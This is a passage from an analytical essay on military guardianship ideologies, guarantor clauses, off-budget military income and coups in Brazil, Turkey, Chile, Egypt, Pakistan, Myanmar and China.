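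Not every army believes that it guards the nation. Cizre notes that the armed forces in most of post-communist Europe had little public support and that, because communist parties had controlled them, they had a tradition of staying out of politics. In Turkey, soldiers had helped to found the republic in 1923 and claimed a right to watch over it. Military schools taught this belief to new officers, while conscription, state education and the media spread it among civilians.

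Brazil's officers trace a similar role to 1889, when they overthrew the monarchy. They came to regard the armed forces as the country's most patriotic and capable institution, and civilians as undisciplined and easily corrupted. The military ruled from 1964 to 1985 and kept control of officer education and promotions afterwards, so each generation of generals taught and selected the next. According to Akkoyunlu and Lima, the generals who became politically active after 2015 had trained at the height of the dictatorship. An officer may take forty years to rise from cadet to the high command, so academy teaching can affect politics long after the regime that set it has ended. General Eduardo Villas Bôas, who commanded the army from 2015 to 2019, said in 2017 that it still had "the same values, the same principles and the same objectives" as in 1964, though circumstances had changed.

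Officers with the same schooling do not all think alike. *Back to Center Stage* (Amorim Neto and Acácio 2020) quotes a retired general, Francisco Mamede Brito Filho, who attended the academy in the same years as the high command of the time. He said that active-duty officers who joined the government and called it a mission were sending a "blatantly distorted institutional message". Training may be just as unreliable at instilling values in AI systems.

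### Four legal texts

Turkey's junta enacted the Internal Service Law in 1961. The law mostly concerns discipline and duties within the forces, but its Article 35 gave them the duty to protect and look after the Turkish homeland and the republic as the constitution defines it. The article did not specify who decides that the republic is in danger or who gives the order to act. The commanders relied on this duty in their 1971 memorandum. The generals who seized power in 1980 cited it again, which let them claim to be protecting the constitutional republic while they suspended its constitution.

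Chile's 1980 constitution was vague about what the army protected. Article 90 described the armed forces as essential to national security and required them to guarantee the "institutional order of the Republic". This could mean the elected government or the rules that shielded the army from that government. On the second reading, a president who tried to amend those rules was threatening the order the army had to guarantee. The National Security Council, where the commanders sat, could formally object to anything it thought seriously endangered the foundations of that order.

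Article 142 of Brazil's 1988 constitution places the armed forces under the supreme authority of the president. They must defend the country, guarantee the constitutional branches of government and, on the initiative of any of these branches, guarantee law and order. The article contains no rule for what the army should do if two branches are in conflict. Some conservatives, notably the jurist Ives Gandra Martins, argued that one branch could ask the army to settle the dispute. Brazilians call this a "moderating power", after the emperor's authority over the other branches in the nineteenth century. An obvious weakness of the argument is that a president in conflict with Congress or the courts would command the army that was supposed to settle the dispute.

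Portugal's 1976 constitution created a guardian institution, the Council of the Revolution. Officers had overthrown a civilian dictatorship two years earlier, and the constitution grew out of a pact between their movement and the four main parties. *Brazil and Portugal* (Bruneau, 2019) describes the council as unelected and exclusively military. The council had the final say over the armed forces and defence policy. It also served as the constitutional court and struck down several laws passed by parliament. Its chairman, General António Ramalho Eanes, was also the elected president and chief of the general staff.

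Portugal's constitution made the Council of the Revolution the guarantor of fidelity to the spirit of the 1974 revolution. This standard was at least as vague as the "institutional order" in Chile's constitution, but it was clear who applied it. Turkish and Brazilian officers had to stretch a general clause to justify intervening, while Portuguese officers could annul a law through an ordinary legal procedure until a constitutional revision abolished the council in 1982. Portugal also shows that guardianship need not be conservative, since the Communist Party was among those who opposed that revision.

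### Brazil's intervention without a coup

Brazil's president Dilma Rousseff, of the left-wing Workers' Party, was impeached and removed from office in 2016. Her vice-president, Michel Temer, succeeded her, and Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain, won the 2018 election. Akkoyunlu and Lima describe a "stealth intervention" under Temer and Bolsonaro, which they attribute to a group of mostly army generals.

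Much of what the generals did was public, but it counts as "stealth" because each step was small and many had precedents, so there was no single event to resist. A memorandum such as Turkey's in 1971 leads to a government's resignation and draws criticism at home and abroad. In Brazil no government collapsed, and the generals gained a reputation as a moderating influence on Bolsonaro. This account treats Rousseff's removal as the work of Congress, although two generals were already in contact with her successor.

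The first of Akkoyunlu and Lima's three conditions is an army with a guardian ideology and enough legal privileges to enter politics with little difficulty or risk. Brazil's constitution, for example, did not bar active-duty officers from civilian posts, and a 1979 amnesty still protected soldiers from prosecution for crimes committed under the dictatorship.

The second is a long crisis that damages public confidence in democracy. Brazil had a recession, rising violence and a huge corruption scandal. In Pew Research Center surveys, satisfaction with democracy fell from 66 percent in 2013 to 16 percent in 2018, and 38 percent of Brazilians favoured military rule in 2017. Senior officers encouraged the protests against the political class while publicly ruling out a coup. Augusto Heleno, a retired general close to Bolsonaro, said in 2018 that the way forward was the next election.

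The third is a president who wants the army's help. Temer had no popular mandate and faced corruption charges. Bolsonaro had no strong party, but he had attended the same academy as many of the generals and shared their outlook.

Akkoyunlu and Lima support the argument with the case of Itamar Franco, who became president in 1992 after another impeachment. He too was weak, leaned on the army and gave officers many ministries. But memories of the dictatorship were fresh and no major social group was calling for military intervention, so the generals mostly confined themselves to protecting their privileges. The comparison is useful, but one earlier case cannot show that all three conditions are necessary.

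Their evidence covers all five areas of decision that Croissant and colleagues proposed:

| Area | Before May 2016 | By 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite recruitment | Officers could hold public office | Officers sat in the cabinet, retired generals had advised the president of the Supreme Court, and the army had put pressure on a case that decided who could stand for president |
| Public policy | Civilians ran every ministry unrelated to security | Officers ran several, including health, and soldiers were exempt from a national pension reform |
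| Internal security | Civilian courts tried soldiers for crimes against civilians | Military courts tried those committed during operations, and a general controlled all intelligence work |
| External defence | Civilians and officers shared control of defence strategy | Officers had more influence over strategy and over policy on Venezuela and the Amazon |
| Military organisation | The forces controlled their own education, promotions and equipment | No change |

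In Brazil, Rousseff gave active-duty officers an average of 9 middle and senior government posts a year, Temer 29 and Bolsonaro 82. At the state oil company Petrobras, the number of officers in senior management rose from 9 in January 2019 to 92 in March 2021. During the pandemic Bolsonaro put an active-duty general with no health policy experience in charge of the health ministry, and within a month the general had brought in 15 more officers.

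Appointments alone do not prove military control, because an officer in a ministry may just carry out the president's wishes. Akkoyunlu and Lima make this distinction when they compare Brazil with Peru under Alberto Fujimori and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro. Officers held important posts in those countries too, but their armed forces lost autonomy to the president. Brazil's armed forces kept their autonomy, and in March 2021 all three service commanders resigned after Bolsonaro dismissed a defence minister who had resisted his demands for personal loyalty.

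### Reaction or conviction

Pion-Berlin and Acácio argued that officers mostly act at the request of elected leaders, and that ideology and the pursuit of power no longer motivate soldiers. They wrote that "we are not talking about autonomous military decisions". Many scholars likewise regard armies as reactive, intervening only when a government threatens their budgets, autonomy or protection from prosecution.

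The Brazilian generals appear to have acted without waiting for a request. Temer wrote in his autobiography that Villas Bôas, the army commander, and another general, Sérgio Etchegoyen, met him secretly in 2015 and 2016 to discuss what would happen after Rousseff. The writer who arranged the meetings said that Villas Bôas had approached Temer. No president ordered the public warning that Villas Bôas issued in April 2018, before the Supreme Court ruled on Lula, the Workers' Party's candidate. Villas Bôas later said that "prevention is better than the cure", hinting that the army might have acted if Lula had stayed free.

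The request explains more after Bolsonaro took office. Amorim Neto and Acácio point out that his party won only about 10 percent of the seats in the lower house, so he needed ministers from outside the parties and feared impeachment. Filling the government with officers helped deter Congress from removing him. He also gave the armed forces higher pay, more favorable pension terms and more money for equipment.

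It is harder to judge whether the generals had been defending their interests. In December 2014 a national truth commission published the names of people it suspected of human rights abuses under the dictatorship, including Etchegoyen's father. In 2015 Rousseff tried to give civilians control of promotions and retirements. She also removed the ministerial rank of the Institutional Security Office, which a general had always led. Two generals who approached her deputy that year therefore had institutional grievances as well as political opinions.

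But those threats had mostly passed by 2018. Rousseff's government had suspended the decree on promotions, the truth commission could not punish anyone, and Temer had restored the security office to ministerial rank. The Workers' Party was out of power, and from prison Lula sent the generals conciliatory messages through his former defence ministers. The army interfered most boldly when it had little to fear from Lula, which is the best evidence that conviction mattered. Villas Bôas himself gave an ideological explanation, complaining that the left had adopted political correctness, including theories of gender, after the collapse of communism.

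The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Akkoyunlu and Lima make a willing president one of their three conditions. In the same year as his article with Pion-Berlin, Acácio wrote with Amorim Neto that officers supported Bolsonaro partly out of anti-communism and "military salvationism", their view of themselves as the nation's moral guardians. Interest and belief are also hard to separate in the quarrel over the truth commission, because officers were defending both their colleagues and a flattering version of their history.

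Littlefield and Block (2023), in *Identity, Conflict and Discourse*, offer a different explanation, based on divisions within the army. They distinguish interventionist officers, who want to use the army's power in a crisis, from legal-institutionalists, who want to keep that power but fear that using it will divide the forces. They argue that commanders speak out most on issues likely to cause conflict between these groups, partly to reassure their own officers. Their evidence comes mainly from Villas Bôas's public statements between 2016 and 2018. The theory fits his remark that events might have got out of control if he had not spoken before the Lula ruling. It also implies that a public threat can reflect a commander's worries about his officers as well as an attempt to influence politicians.

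### The plot after the 2022 election

Lula was free to stand again in October 2022 and beat Bolsonaro by less than two percentage points. Bolsonaro's supporters camped outside army bases, many of them calling for intervention under Article 142. Bolsonaro discussed a draft decree to overturn the result with the heads of the armed services. The army and air force commanders later testified that they had refused to take part, and that the navy commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, had offered his support. Lula took office on 1 January 2023. A week later a crowd stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

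The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the moderating-power argument in April 2024, in a case a political party had brought in 2020. It held that Article 142 does not let the armed forces arbitrate between the branches of government, and that the president cannot use his command of them against Congress or the courts. Justice Flávio Dino proposed sending the ruling to the defence ministry for distribution to military units and officer schools. The ruling removed the best legal excuse for an intervention, but it did not change the article's wording or the army's control of those schools.

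In September 2025 a panel of the court convicted Bolsonaro and seven others over the plot, by four votes to one. Bolsonaro received 27 years and three months. Four of the others had been among the country's most senior officers:

- General Walter Braga Netto, his running mate and former defence minister, received 26 years
- Admiral Garnier received 24 years
- General Heleno received 21 years
- General Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, another former defence minister, received 19 years

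Heleno had recommended elections over coups when his side expected to win. His criminal conviction suggests that stealth intervention may be a stage rather than a settled preference, since some officers who had gained power under an elected ally were willing to break the law when that ally lost.

Bolsonaro's punishment has since begun to soften. The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law that could reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's* (2026) reports that he is serving his sentence under house arrest. On 6 December 2026 a majority of the Supreme Court voted to uphold a law, enacted by Congress in May, that changes how courts calculate sentences for attempted coups. O Dia's *STF forma maioria para validar Dosimetria, que beneficia Bolsonaro* (2026) estimates that his term could fall to 20 years, but the court has yet to recalculate it. La diaria's *El Supremo Tribunal Federal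 brasileño validó una ley que puede reducir la* (2026) reports that the law can also help others convicted over the plot and the January 2023 attacks. The Workers' Party, whose candidate Lula defeated Bolsonaro's son Flávio in this year's presidential election, called the decision a setback.

The armed forces still have to decide whether the convicted men remain officers. Only the Superior Military Court can strip their ranks, and ten of its fifteen judges are serving generals and admirals. RedeTV!'s *Jair Bolsonaro e generais têm julgamento de patentes no STM adiado para* (2026) reports that the court has postponed the cases to 2027 and that the convicted officers still receive military pay. Bahia Notícias' *Ala de tribunal militar deve rever provas do STF para manter patente* reports that some of the judges are likely to re-examine the Supreme Court's evidence so that Heleno and Nogueira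 can keep their ranks. The military court cannot shorten the prison sentences, but if it lets the generals keep their ranks, younger officers will see that the armed forces do not consider the plot dishonourable.

### What the belief adds to force and interest

An army that has weapons, and privileges to protect, could maintain a veto without believing that it guards the nation. Self-interest can explain why officers guard their budgets, promotions and immunity, but not why Turkish commanders wanted to regulate Koran courses or why a Brazilian army commander cared about theories of gender. An army with a guardian ideology treats such subjects as its business, so it is more likely to claim broad tutelary power than a few reserved domains.

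The belief also makes an army harder to buy off. Brazil's Workers' Party governments raised the military budget, gave officers more control over defence strategy and secured them command of a United Nations mission in Haiti, but leading generals still wanted to keep the party out of office. For such an army, the value of governing in the no-coup condition includes keeping particular people out of power, and concessions of money or autonomy cannot replace that.

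A shared belief can also help officers act together. An officer who joins a coup takes a great risk if the rest of the army stays in barracks. Common schooling and a clause that seems to make intervention lawful give each officer some reason to expect that others will obey, which raises the chance of success. This is probably the main practical use of guarantor clauses, since a court is unlikely to stop a coup already under way.

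But this belief alone did not determine what Brazil's commanders did in 2022. They had similar training and served under the same Article 142, yet they disagreed about what guarding the constitution required. The two who refused to support a coup may have respected the law, or they may have expected the coup to fail.

The belief that the army guards the nation can even restrain it, because officers who claim to act for the nation need some sign that the nation wants them to. Akkoyunlu and Lima note that Brazil's armed forces have historically avoided political action unless major groups in society were calling for it. Protesters camped outside the bases in 2022 were calling for it, but Lula had just won more than 60 million votes.

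## Military income outside the civilian budget

In most democracies, elected politicians approve the army's budget each year. They can ask how the army spent the last budget and threaten to cut the next one, but an army with its own income has less reason to fear that threat. If the income is also secret, legislators cannot weigh spending on weapons against spending on schools, and officers can steal more easily. Officers and their business partners then have a stake in keeping civilians away from the money. Under the no-coup condition, such income makes a concession to the army more secure, because civilians cannot withdraw it just by passing a smaller budget.

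The arms research institute SIPRI lists Indonesia, Myanmar, Peru, Turkey and Venezuela among the countries that regularly fund part of their armed forces with money from outside the civilian budget. It estimates that this money raised Venezuela's military spending 26 percent above the approved level between 2005 and 2015. But the Venezuelan president alone managed the oil fund that supplied it, so the army remained under his control even though it avoided parliament's.

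### Chile's tax on copper

In 1958 Chile and Argentina quarrelled over Snipe, an islet in the far south, and Chile found itself poorly armed. *La paralización del mecanismo de financiamiento de las capacidades estratégicas* (Carrasco Astudillo, 2025) reports that the elected government of Carlos Ibáñez responded with a 15 percent tax on copper mining profits to buy and maintain weapons. From 1973 the armed forces received 10 percent of the state's copper export revenue. According to SIPRI, this came to about a quarter of military spending.

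In 1987 Pinochet's government extended the levy from copper to all foreign sales by Codelco, the state copper company, and raised the guaranteed minimum from $90 million to $180 million a year. If the levy brought in less, the treasury had to pay the difference. The armed forces therefore had a guaranteed income that could rise when copper was expensive.

Mining Journal's *Codelco military funding change gets closer* reports that Codelco's military funding went into three secret accounts at the central bank, one each for the army, navy and air force. The armed forces also nominated one of Codelco's directors. The full text of the funding law was secret until December 2016.

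The finance and defence ministers had to approve spending by decree, so an elected government could refuse a particular purchase. But it could not move the money to another ministry, and Congress had no vote on the spending.

### Pensions, charities and companies

Turkey's military pension fund, OYAK, grew into a conglomerate. The junta that seized power in 1960 created it by law the following year and required career officers to pay in 10 percent of their salaries. OYAK invested the contributions in industry and received generous tax exemptions. It has made cars with Renault since the early 1970s, and in 2006 it paid almost $2.8 billion for a controlling stake in Erdemir, a large steelmaker.

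OYAK's profits belong to its members, who receive them mainly when they retire, so the general staff cannot spend them on weapons that parliament has refused to fund. The fund matters politically because it gives officers a personal interest in how the government treats large companies and gives some of those companies a military partner.

Pakistan's armed forces run businesses through welfare foundations. The Fauji Foundation, a charitable trust set up in 1954 for former soldiers, owns companies in fertiliser, cement, food and energy. The army and the navy set up foundations in 1971 and 1982, both under military rulers. In her book *Military Inc.* (2007), the political scientist Ayesha Siddiqa called this kind of wealth "Milbus", meaning military capital that benefits soldiers, especially officers, without appearing in the defence budget. She included land in it, and estimated that the armed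 forces controlled 11.58 million acres, about 12 percent of all state land. Much of this serves military purposes, but officers also receive farmland and building plots for themselves.

In June 2023 Pakistan's government created the Special Investment Facilitation Council to attract foreign investors to farming, mining, energy and other industries. The prime minister chairs its highest committee, the army chief sits on it, and officers help run the council day to day. The council gives the army a say over other people's investments, though it does not itself provide the army with income. This influence may give the army more political power than another fertiliser company would.

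Egypt's armed forces own firms directly. In *Politics of Military Authoritarianism in North Africa* (Sayigh and Toronto, 2021), Risa Brooks traces this arrangement to President Anwar Sadat. His 1979 peace treaty with Israel left the army with less to do in the Sinai, and he compensated it with a larger role in the civilian economy through the National Service Projects Organization, which also provided jobs for military personnel. Military firms expanded under Mubarak and again under President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi. They pay no taxes, answer to neither the legislature nor the civilian bureaucracy, and can often use conscripts as labour.

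Nobody outside the armed forces knows how large the Egyptian military's economy is. In 2016 Sisi put it at no more than 2 percent of national output, while some outside guesses have reached 40 percent. Yezid Sayigh, who has studied it for many years, thinks the military also has a political reason to expand. In his view, armies across North Africa see private business as a potential challenger and want to keep it weak.

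Myanmar's juntas founded two conglomerates, Myanmar Economic Holdings in 1990 and the Myanmar Economic Corporation in 1997. In 2019 a United Nations fact-finding mission found that they owned more than a hundred businesses, in fields from gems to banking. The elected government that took office in 2016 controlled neither conglomerate. Military units and individual soldiers own the shares of the first, and the defence ministry owns the second. An elected government would normally control the ministry, but Myanmar's 2008 constitution let the commander-in-chief choose the defence minister.

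### Governments that could not afford their armies

Diwan argues that rulers who need a large army have to keep it content, and that those who cannot do so from the budget let it earn money through business. He compares three countries whose armies later overthrew their governments.

| Country | State finances | Military spending | Business before the coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Oil revenue halved between 2007 and 2017, but the government drew on its reserves | Rose from 8 to over 15 percent of government spending, 2008 to 2017 | The army stayed largely out of business |
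| Egypt | State spending fell from 62 percent of national income in 1981 to 33 percent when Mubarak fell in 2011 | Fell from 8 percent of national income in 1984 to about 2 percent in 2015 | The army became one of the country's largest economic operators |
| Sudan | Oil revenue fell from 16 percent of national income in 2007 to under 1 percent in 2017 | Rose from 21 to about 31 percent of government spending, 2007 to 2017 | A paramilitary force financed itself, partly by smuggling gold and weapons |

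Algeria and Egypt fit the argument well. Algeria's defence spending passed $10 billion in 2015, double its 2008 level, so its generals had little need for income from companies. In Egypt, Mubarak was cutting the state roughly in half and needed another way to reward his officers.

Sudan fits the pattern less well. Its government was the most desperate of the three and cut public spending from 21 to 10 percent of national income, yet it kept paying the regular army from the budget. President Omar al-Bashir pushed only the Rapid Support Forces, a separate force he had created to control the Darfur region, to earn their own money. The army's share of the budget rose, but the budget shrank so much that the army's funding still fell from about 4.4 to 3.1 percent of national income, according to Diwan's figures.

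If Brooks is right, Sadat offered the Egyptian army a place in the economy when state spending was near its peak, because peace had taken away part of the army's work. A shortage of money therefore cannot explain how the arrangement began, though Mubarak's later cuts probably explain why the military economy grew so large.

### Whether the money creates the power

The order of events in several countries suggests that armies acquire their own income because they are already powerful. The Turkish and Burmese armies founded their conglomerates after seizing power. Pinochet's government had been in office for fourteen years when it doubled the minimum yield of the copper levy. Diwan describes the same sequence after the recent coups in Algeria, Egypt and Sudan, where the new rulers jailed, exiled or expropriated the businessmen closest to their predecessors. They wanted to keep large companies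 from financing their opponents as well as to make money.

Algeria also shows that an army can hold political power without owning businesses. Its generals had no major business holdings in 2019, when they removed President Abdelaziz Bouteflika. Their money came from the ordinary state budget, which civilians could in principle have cut.

An army with an income guaranteed by law may still be weak. Eduardo Frei Montalva, president of Chile from 1964 to 1970 and father of the Frei who governed in the 1990s, disliked spending on arms and refused to release the copper money. According to Carrasco Astudillo, he withheld $17.8 million from the army, $20.4 million from the navy and $30.7 million from the air force between 1965 and 1970. Carrasco Astudillo, who favours stable military funding, treats this as illegal. The legal claim was not enough to secure the money, so officers used troops to press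 for funds. In 1969 General Roberto Viaux shut himself in the barracks of the Tacna regiment to demand more money for the armed forces.

China is a more direct test, because its leaders took the army's businesses away. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Military-Owned Businesses* puts the number of companies held by the People's Liberation Army at about 20,000 at the peak in 1993 and 10,000 to 15,000 in 1998. On 22 July 1998, President Jiang Zemin ordered the army to stop all commercial activity. The government declared the withdrawal complete by 15 December.

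If business income had given the army a veto, the army should have used it against the order to give up its businesses. Mulvenon (2001), in *PLA Divestiture and Civil-Military Relations*, found that the senior command largely supported the order because corruption was damaging the army's reputation, professional officers wanted to prepare for war, and the army was not very good at running companies. Resistance came mainly from logistics departments, the managers of the firms and regional commands, which stood to lose most of their income. Some units gave up bankrupt firms but hid profitable ones or passed them to officers' relatives. An audit in early 1999 found that the army had kept about 15 percent of its businesses.

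The army expected compensation. According to one press report that quoted American diplomats, the government offered about $1.2 billion and the military demanded $24 billion. The 1999 budget included only about 3 billion yuan (roughly $360 million) for the lost income. The sum was so small because the army had understated its firms' profits for years to reduce their taxes, and had told the government that they made just 3.5 billion yuan on revenue of 150 billion. Officers complained loudly that the civilians had duped them. Mulvenon thinks the quarrel might have become serious if NATO had not bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, while officials were drawing up long-term budgets, which then became much more generous.

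The Los Angeles Times article *Military Has Given Up Businesses, China Says* called the transfer a significant victory for Jiang. The case suggests that owning thousands of companies does not by itself let an army defy its government. The comparison with elected governments is limited because the Communist Party had other ways of controlling the army, and Jiang chaired the commission that commanded it. He was also offering to replace the income, so the army would lose less money by obeying.

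On this evidence, militaries usually get their own income because they already have power, and the income then helps them keep it. The Chinese case also supports the second point, since the units that earned the most from business most strongly resisted giving it up. Their resistance might have stopped the reform if political leaders had been weaker or the high command had shared in the profits.

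### The end of the copper law

Chile's civilians abolished the copper levy only after the army had lost most of its constitutional protection. A bill to replace the levy reached Congress in 2011 but stalled in the Senate from 2012 to 2018. SIPRI attributes the repeal to a military corruption scandal and to lower copper prices, which left Codelco struggling to pay. Investigators found that an estimated $11 million had been stolen through irregular arms purchases between 2010 and 2014, and army officers faced fraud charges in 2018. The centre-right president, Sebastián Piñera, and the centre-left majority in Congress both wanted the law gone. The final vote took place on 24 July 2019 (Sherwood, 2019, *Chilean lawmakers abolish law requiring Codelco to finance military*), and the new law took effect that September.

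Codelco still pays the tax, but the money now goes to the general budget. The rate stays at 10 percent until 2028 and then falls by 2.5 percentage points a year, reaching zero in 2032. Two funds replaced the military's accounts: a multi-year fund for equipment and a contingency fund for wars, international crises and disasters that damage equipment. Congress approves the annual contributions, and the comptroller general audits them.

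The detailed rules came much later, in Diario Oficial's *Aprueba reglamento de financiamiento de las capacidades estratégicas de la Defensa Nacional* (2026). A council of five manages the multi-year fund. Three members come from the defence ministry, one represents the finance minister and one the president. The council may invite officers to attend, but they cannot vote.

Some of the old privileges survive. The annual contribution may not fall below the average of the previous six years, and ministers still authorise spending by secret decree. SIPRI criticises both rules, because the floor applies even when the state is short of money and the secrecy hides what the armed forces actually spend. But elected politicians agreed to the floor in an open vote, so it is closer to policy insulation than to a reserved domain by Valenzuela's test.

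Governments have not always kept to the floor either. The budget law for 2024 postponed the payments into both funds, and the law for 2025 postponed those into the contingency fund. Carrasco Astudillo argues that a one-year budget law cannot lawfully suspend a permanent statute. He also objects that the suspensions leave defence dependent on current political will, although he accepts that weapons projects still received money. His legal argument may be right, but the dependence he objects to means that politicians decide each year what to spend on defence, which the copper law had prevented.

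The think tank Libertad y Desarrollo (LyD) notes in *Principales aspectos Proyecto de Ley de Presupuestos 2026* (2025) that the contingency fund was to receive no money for a third year in 2026. The multi-year fund was to receive $490 million, a figure that Dipres' *Informe ejecucion mensual periodo 2026* (2026) confirms. LyD complains that part of this money would pay for ordinary naval fuel and for maintaining ships that are not warships.

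President José Antonio Kast's government has since exempted defence from budget cuts and undertaken to double investment and make the first full contribution under the 2019 law, according to *Gobierno excluye a Defensa de los recortes presupuestarios y anuncia histórica inversión* (Carvajal Vega, 2026). *Menos plata para todo… excepto Defensa* (El Mostrador, 2026) puts the proposed increase in the military budget for 2027 at 7.6 percent and links it to a diplomatic dispute with Argentina over the Strait of Magellan. A dispute with Argentina also led to the copper law in 1958. This time the government had to put its request in the annual budget, which Congress passed on 25 November, according to *Con acuerdo y con un mayor gasto que el original* (Valdenegro, 2026).

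## When armies with reserved domains seized government anyway

The no-coup condition implies that an army that controls its own budget and promotions and has a say over security policy should gain little by also taking office. But some armies have done so. The political scientist Sharan Grewal writes in Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization?* that coups ended over 61 percent of the democracies that collapsed between 1789 and 2008. The armies that staged coups in Pakistan, Egypt, Myanmar and Thailand already held vetoes in law or in practice.

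Three kinds of event can lead an army to seize government despite its reserved domains. Civilians may threaten a commander's job or one of the army's prerogatives, and officers may conclude that more losses will follow. An election may weaken the army's allies so much that future losses look likely, even if the army has lost nothing yet. Or a crisis may turn much of the public against the government, which makes a coup more likely to succeed. The first two give the army less reason to stay out of government, but a crisis can tempt even an army whose privileges are safe because it raises the expected gain from a coup.

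### Pakistan, 12 October 1999

By 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif had closed most of the lawful routes for removing him. The president could no longer dismiss him, his party dominated parliament, and a 1997 amendment let party leaders unseat members who voted against the party. In two years he had pushed out a president, a chief justice and the previous head of the armed forces, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Coup rumblings in Islamabad*. That commander, General Jehangir Karamat, resigned in October 1998 after proposing a national security council with a formal role for officers, and the army accepted his departure.

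His successor, General Pervez Musharraf, fell out with Sharif over the fighting with India in the Kargil district of Kashmir in mid-1999. On 20 September the United States warned against a coup. The two men then appeared to make peace. According to the Belfer Center, Sharif negotiated through his brother Shehbaz and gave Musharraf the additional post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff. On 12 October, while Musharraf was on his way home from Sri Lanka, Sharif dismissed him and replaced him with the head of the ISI, General Khwaja Ziauddin.

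State television announced the change of army chief. CPJ's *Pakistan army takes over state television and radio* (1999) reports that troops seized its headquarters at about seven that evening. By 10.20 the channels were back on the air with patriotic songs and old documentaries. Controllers at Karachi refused to let Musharraf's plane land until soldiers took over the airport. Dawn's *Oct 12, 1999, coup and after…* (2013) records that the new rulers suspended parliament and the constitution two days later.

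Prime Minister Sharif had appointed Ziauddin, but Ziauddin commanded none of the army's nine corps. In the preceding weeks, Musharraf had replaced two corps commanders with men he trusted, which Time considered one reason Sharif failed to split the army.

The coup partly fits the commitment problem, since Sharif made a concession to Musharraf and withdrew it when he saw an opportunity. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues fits less well because it concerns the pay of all soldiers. Although the threat from India did not protect Musharraf's job as army chief, it did protect the army's budget, and Sharif was not trying to shrink a force that had fought India only months earlier.

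Karamat's departure also complicates any simple account, because the same prime minister had forced him out as army chief a year earlier without a coup. Perhaps officers could treat one forced resignation as an exception but saw a second removal as a sign that no commander was secure. The outcomes may also have differed simply because the two chiefs were different men.

### Egypt, 2011 to 2013

After President Hosni Mubarak fell in February 2011, the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, a body of senior commanders, governed Egypt. The Muslim Brotherhood won the largest share of seats in the parliamentary election that followed, but in June 2012 the Supreme Constitutional Court dissolved the lower house. On 17 June, the last day of voting for a new president, the council issued a decree that gave it legislative power and control over its own affairs. Other clauses set out when the assembly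 drafting a new constitution could be replaced or made to reconsider its text, according to ConstitutionNet's *The Egyptian Constitutional Declaration Dated 17 June 2012*.

The Brotherhood's Mohamed Morsi won the presidency with just under 52 percent of the vote. On 12 August, a week after militants killed sixteen soldiers in Sinai, he removed the defence minister, Field Marshal Mohamed Hussein Tantawi, and the chief of staff, General Sami Anan. He also cancelled the June decree. *In Egypt, Rule by Constitution or Fiat?* (Schenker 2012) observed that, without a parliament or military leaders able to intervene, little could check Morsi's power. Morsi made General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the head of military intelligence, his new defence minister.

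The commanders lost their decree, but a constitution that voters approved in December 2012 by 63 percent restored much of its substance. The army's position then improved again after the coup:

| Subject | Military decree, June 2012 | Constitution, December 2012 | Constitution, January 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The military council chose the commanders | The defence minister had to be an officer | The military council also had to approve the minister for two presidential terms |
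| Military budget | The military council held all legislative power | The National Defence Council, where officers sat with ministers, approved it | The same council reviewed it, and parliament saw a single figure |
| Declaring war | The president needed the military council's consent | The president had to consult the defence council and win parliament's approval | As before, but with two-thirds of parliament |

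The Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that under Egypt's 2012 constitution, only the National Defence Council would review, even briefly, the army's businesses and its $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. Under Mubarak, parliament had at least nominally approved the defence budget. The army therefore had more formal protection than before the revolution, yet it deposed Morsi about six months after the constitutional referendum.

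One explanation is that officers did not trust written guarantees. Morsi had cancelled one set of military guarantees by announcement, and in November 2012 he temporarily barred the courts from reviewing his decrees. *The Soldier and the Sheikh*, a study of the failed transition, draws on a survey of 2,000 Egyptian military personnel. It reports that Morsi's challenges to the army's constitutional privileges, its monopoly over security decisions, its businesses and its largely secular identity each increased support for the coup. Exiled members of the Brotherhood told its researcher that Morsi had electoral and moral reasons to rein in the army but misjudged how far he could go. The survey is useful, but the soldiers answered its questions about the coup after it had happened, when they had a motive to describe it as necessary.

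The other explanation is opportunity. The army did nothing when Morsi dismissed its two most senior commanders, but it acted when his opponents filled the streets on 30 June 2013, the first anniversary of his inauguration. On 1 July Sisi gave the government 48 hours to meet the protesters' demands. Fanack reports that Morsi offered a national unity government and a review of the constitution, which his opponents thought insufficient. Sisi removed him on 3 July. Brookings' *Ballots versus Bullets* had found that the generals were sensitive to street protest, which had forced most of their earlier concessions to democracy, but in 2013 the largest crowds supported them.

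Sisi's ultimatum resembled the Turkish memorandums, except that Morsi refused to step down. In *Institutional Foundations of Military Coups*, Aydogan (2015) argues that armies stage fewer coups in parliamentary systems because they can influence how parties form coalitions or bring down governments. Aydogan compares Turkey in 1997 with Egypt in 2013. Erbakan depended on deputies whom the commanders could frighten. Egypt had a directly elected president and no lower house, so the army had no parliamentary majority to break up. The argument also fits Pakistan in 1999, where Sharif's majority and the rule against party defections had made a parliamentary system almost as rigid as Egypt's.

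Egypt fits the commitment problem better than Pakistan does, because the army had a written promise and good reason to doubt it. But the timing fits badly. Fear of a stronger government should have been greatest in August 2012, when Morsi was at his most powerful, yet the army removed him when he was weak. The commitment problem may explain why officers wanted him gone, but they acted when they did because of the crisis.

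Brookings' *Armed Institutions in Egyptian Constitutions* found that the post-coup draft kept every military privilege in the 2012 constitution and added others. The Carnegie Endowment's *Comparing Egypt's Constitutions* notes that the police and the judiciary, which had also supported Morsi's removal, gained powers too. Sisi became president in 2014. Constitutional amendments in 2019 made permanent the requirement that the army approve the defence minister, and gave the army a duty to protect the constitution and democracy.

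### Myanmar, 2008 to 2021

Myanmar's army had much stronger legal protection than Egypt's. *Constitutional Coup-Proofing* (Crouch and Sperfeldt, 2025) recounts that the army refused to let the winners of the 1990 election take office and later drafted the 2008 constitution to entrench its rule. The commander-in-chief appointed a quarter of the members of parliament and chose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. A constitutional amendment needed more than three-quarters of parliament, so it could not pass without at least one soldier's vote.

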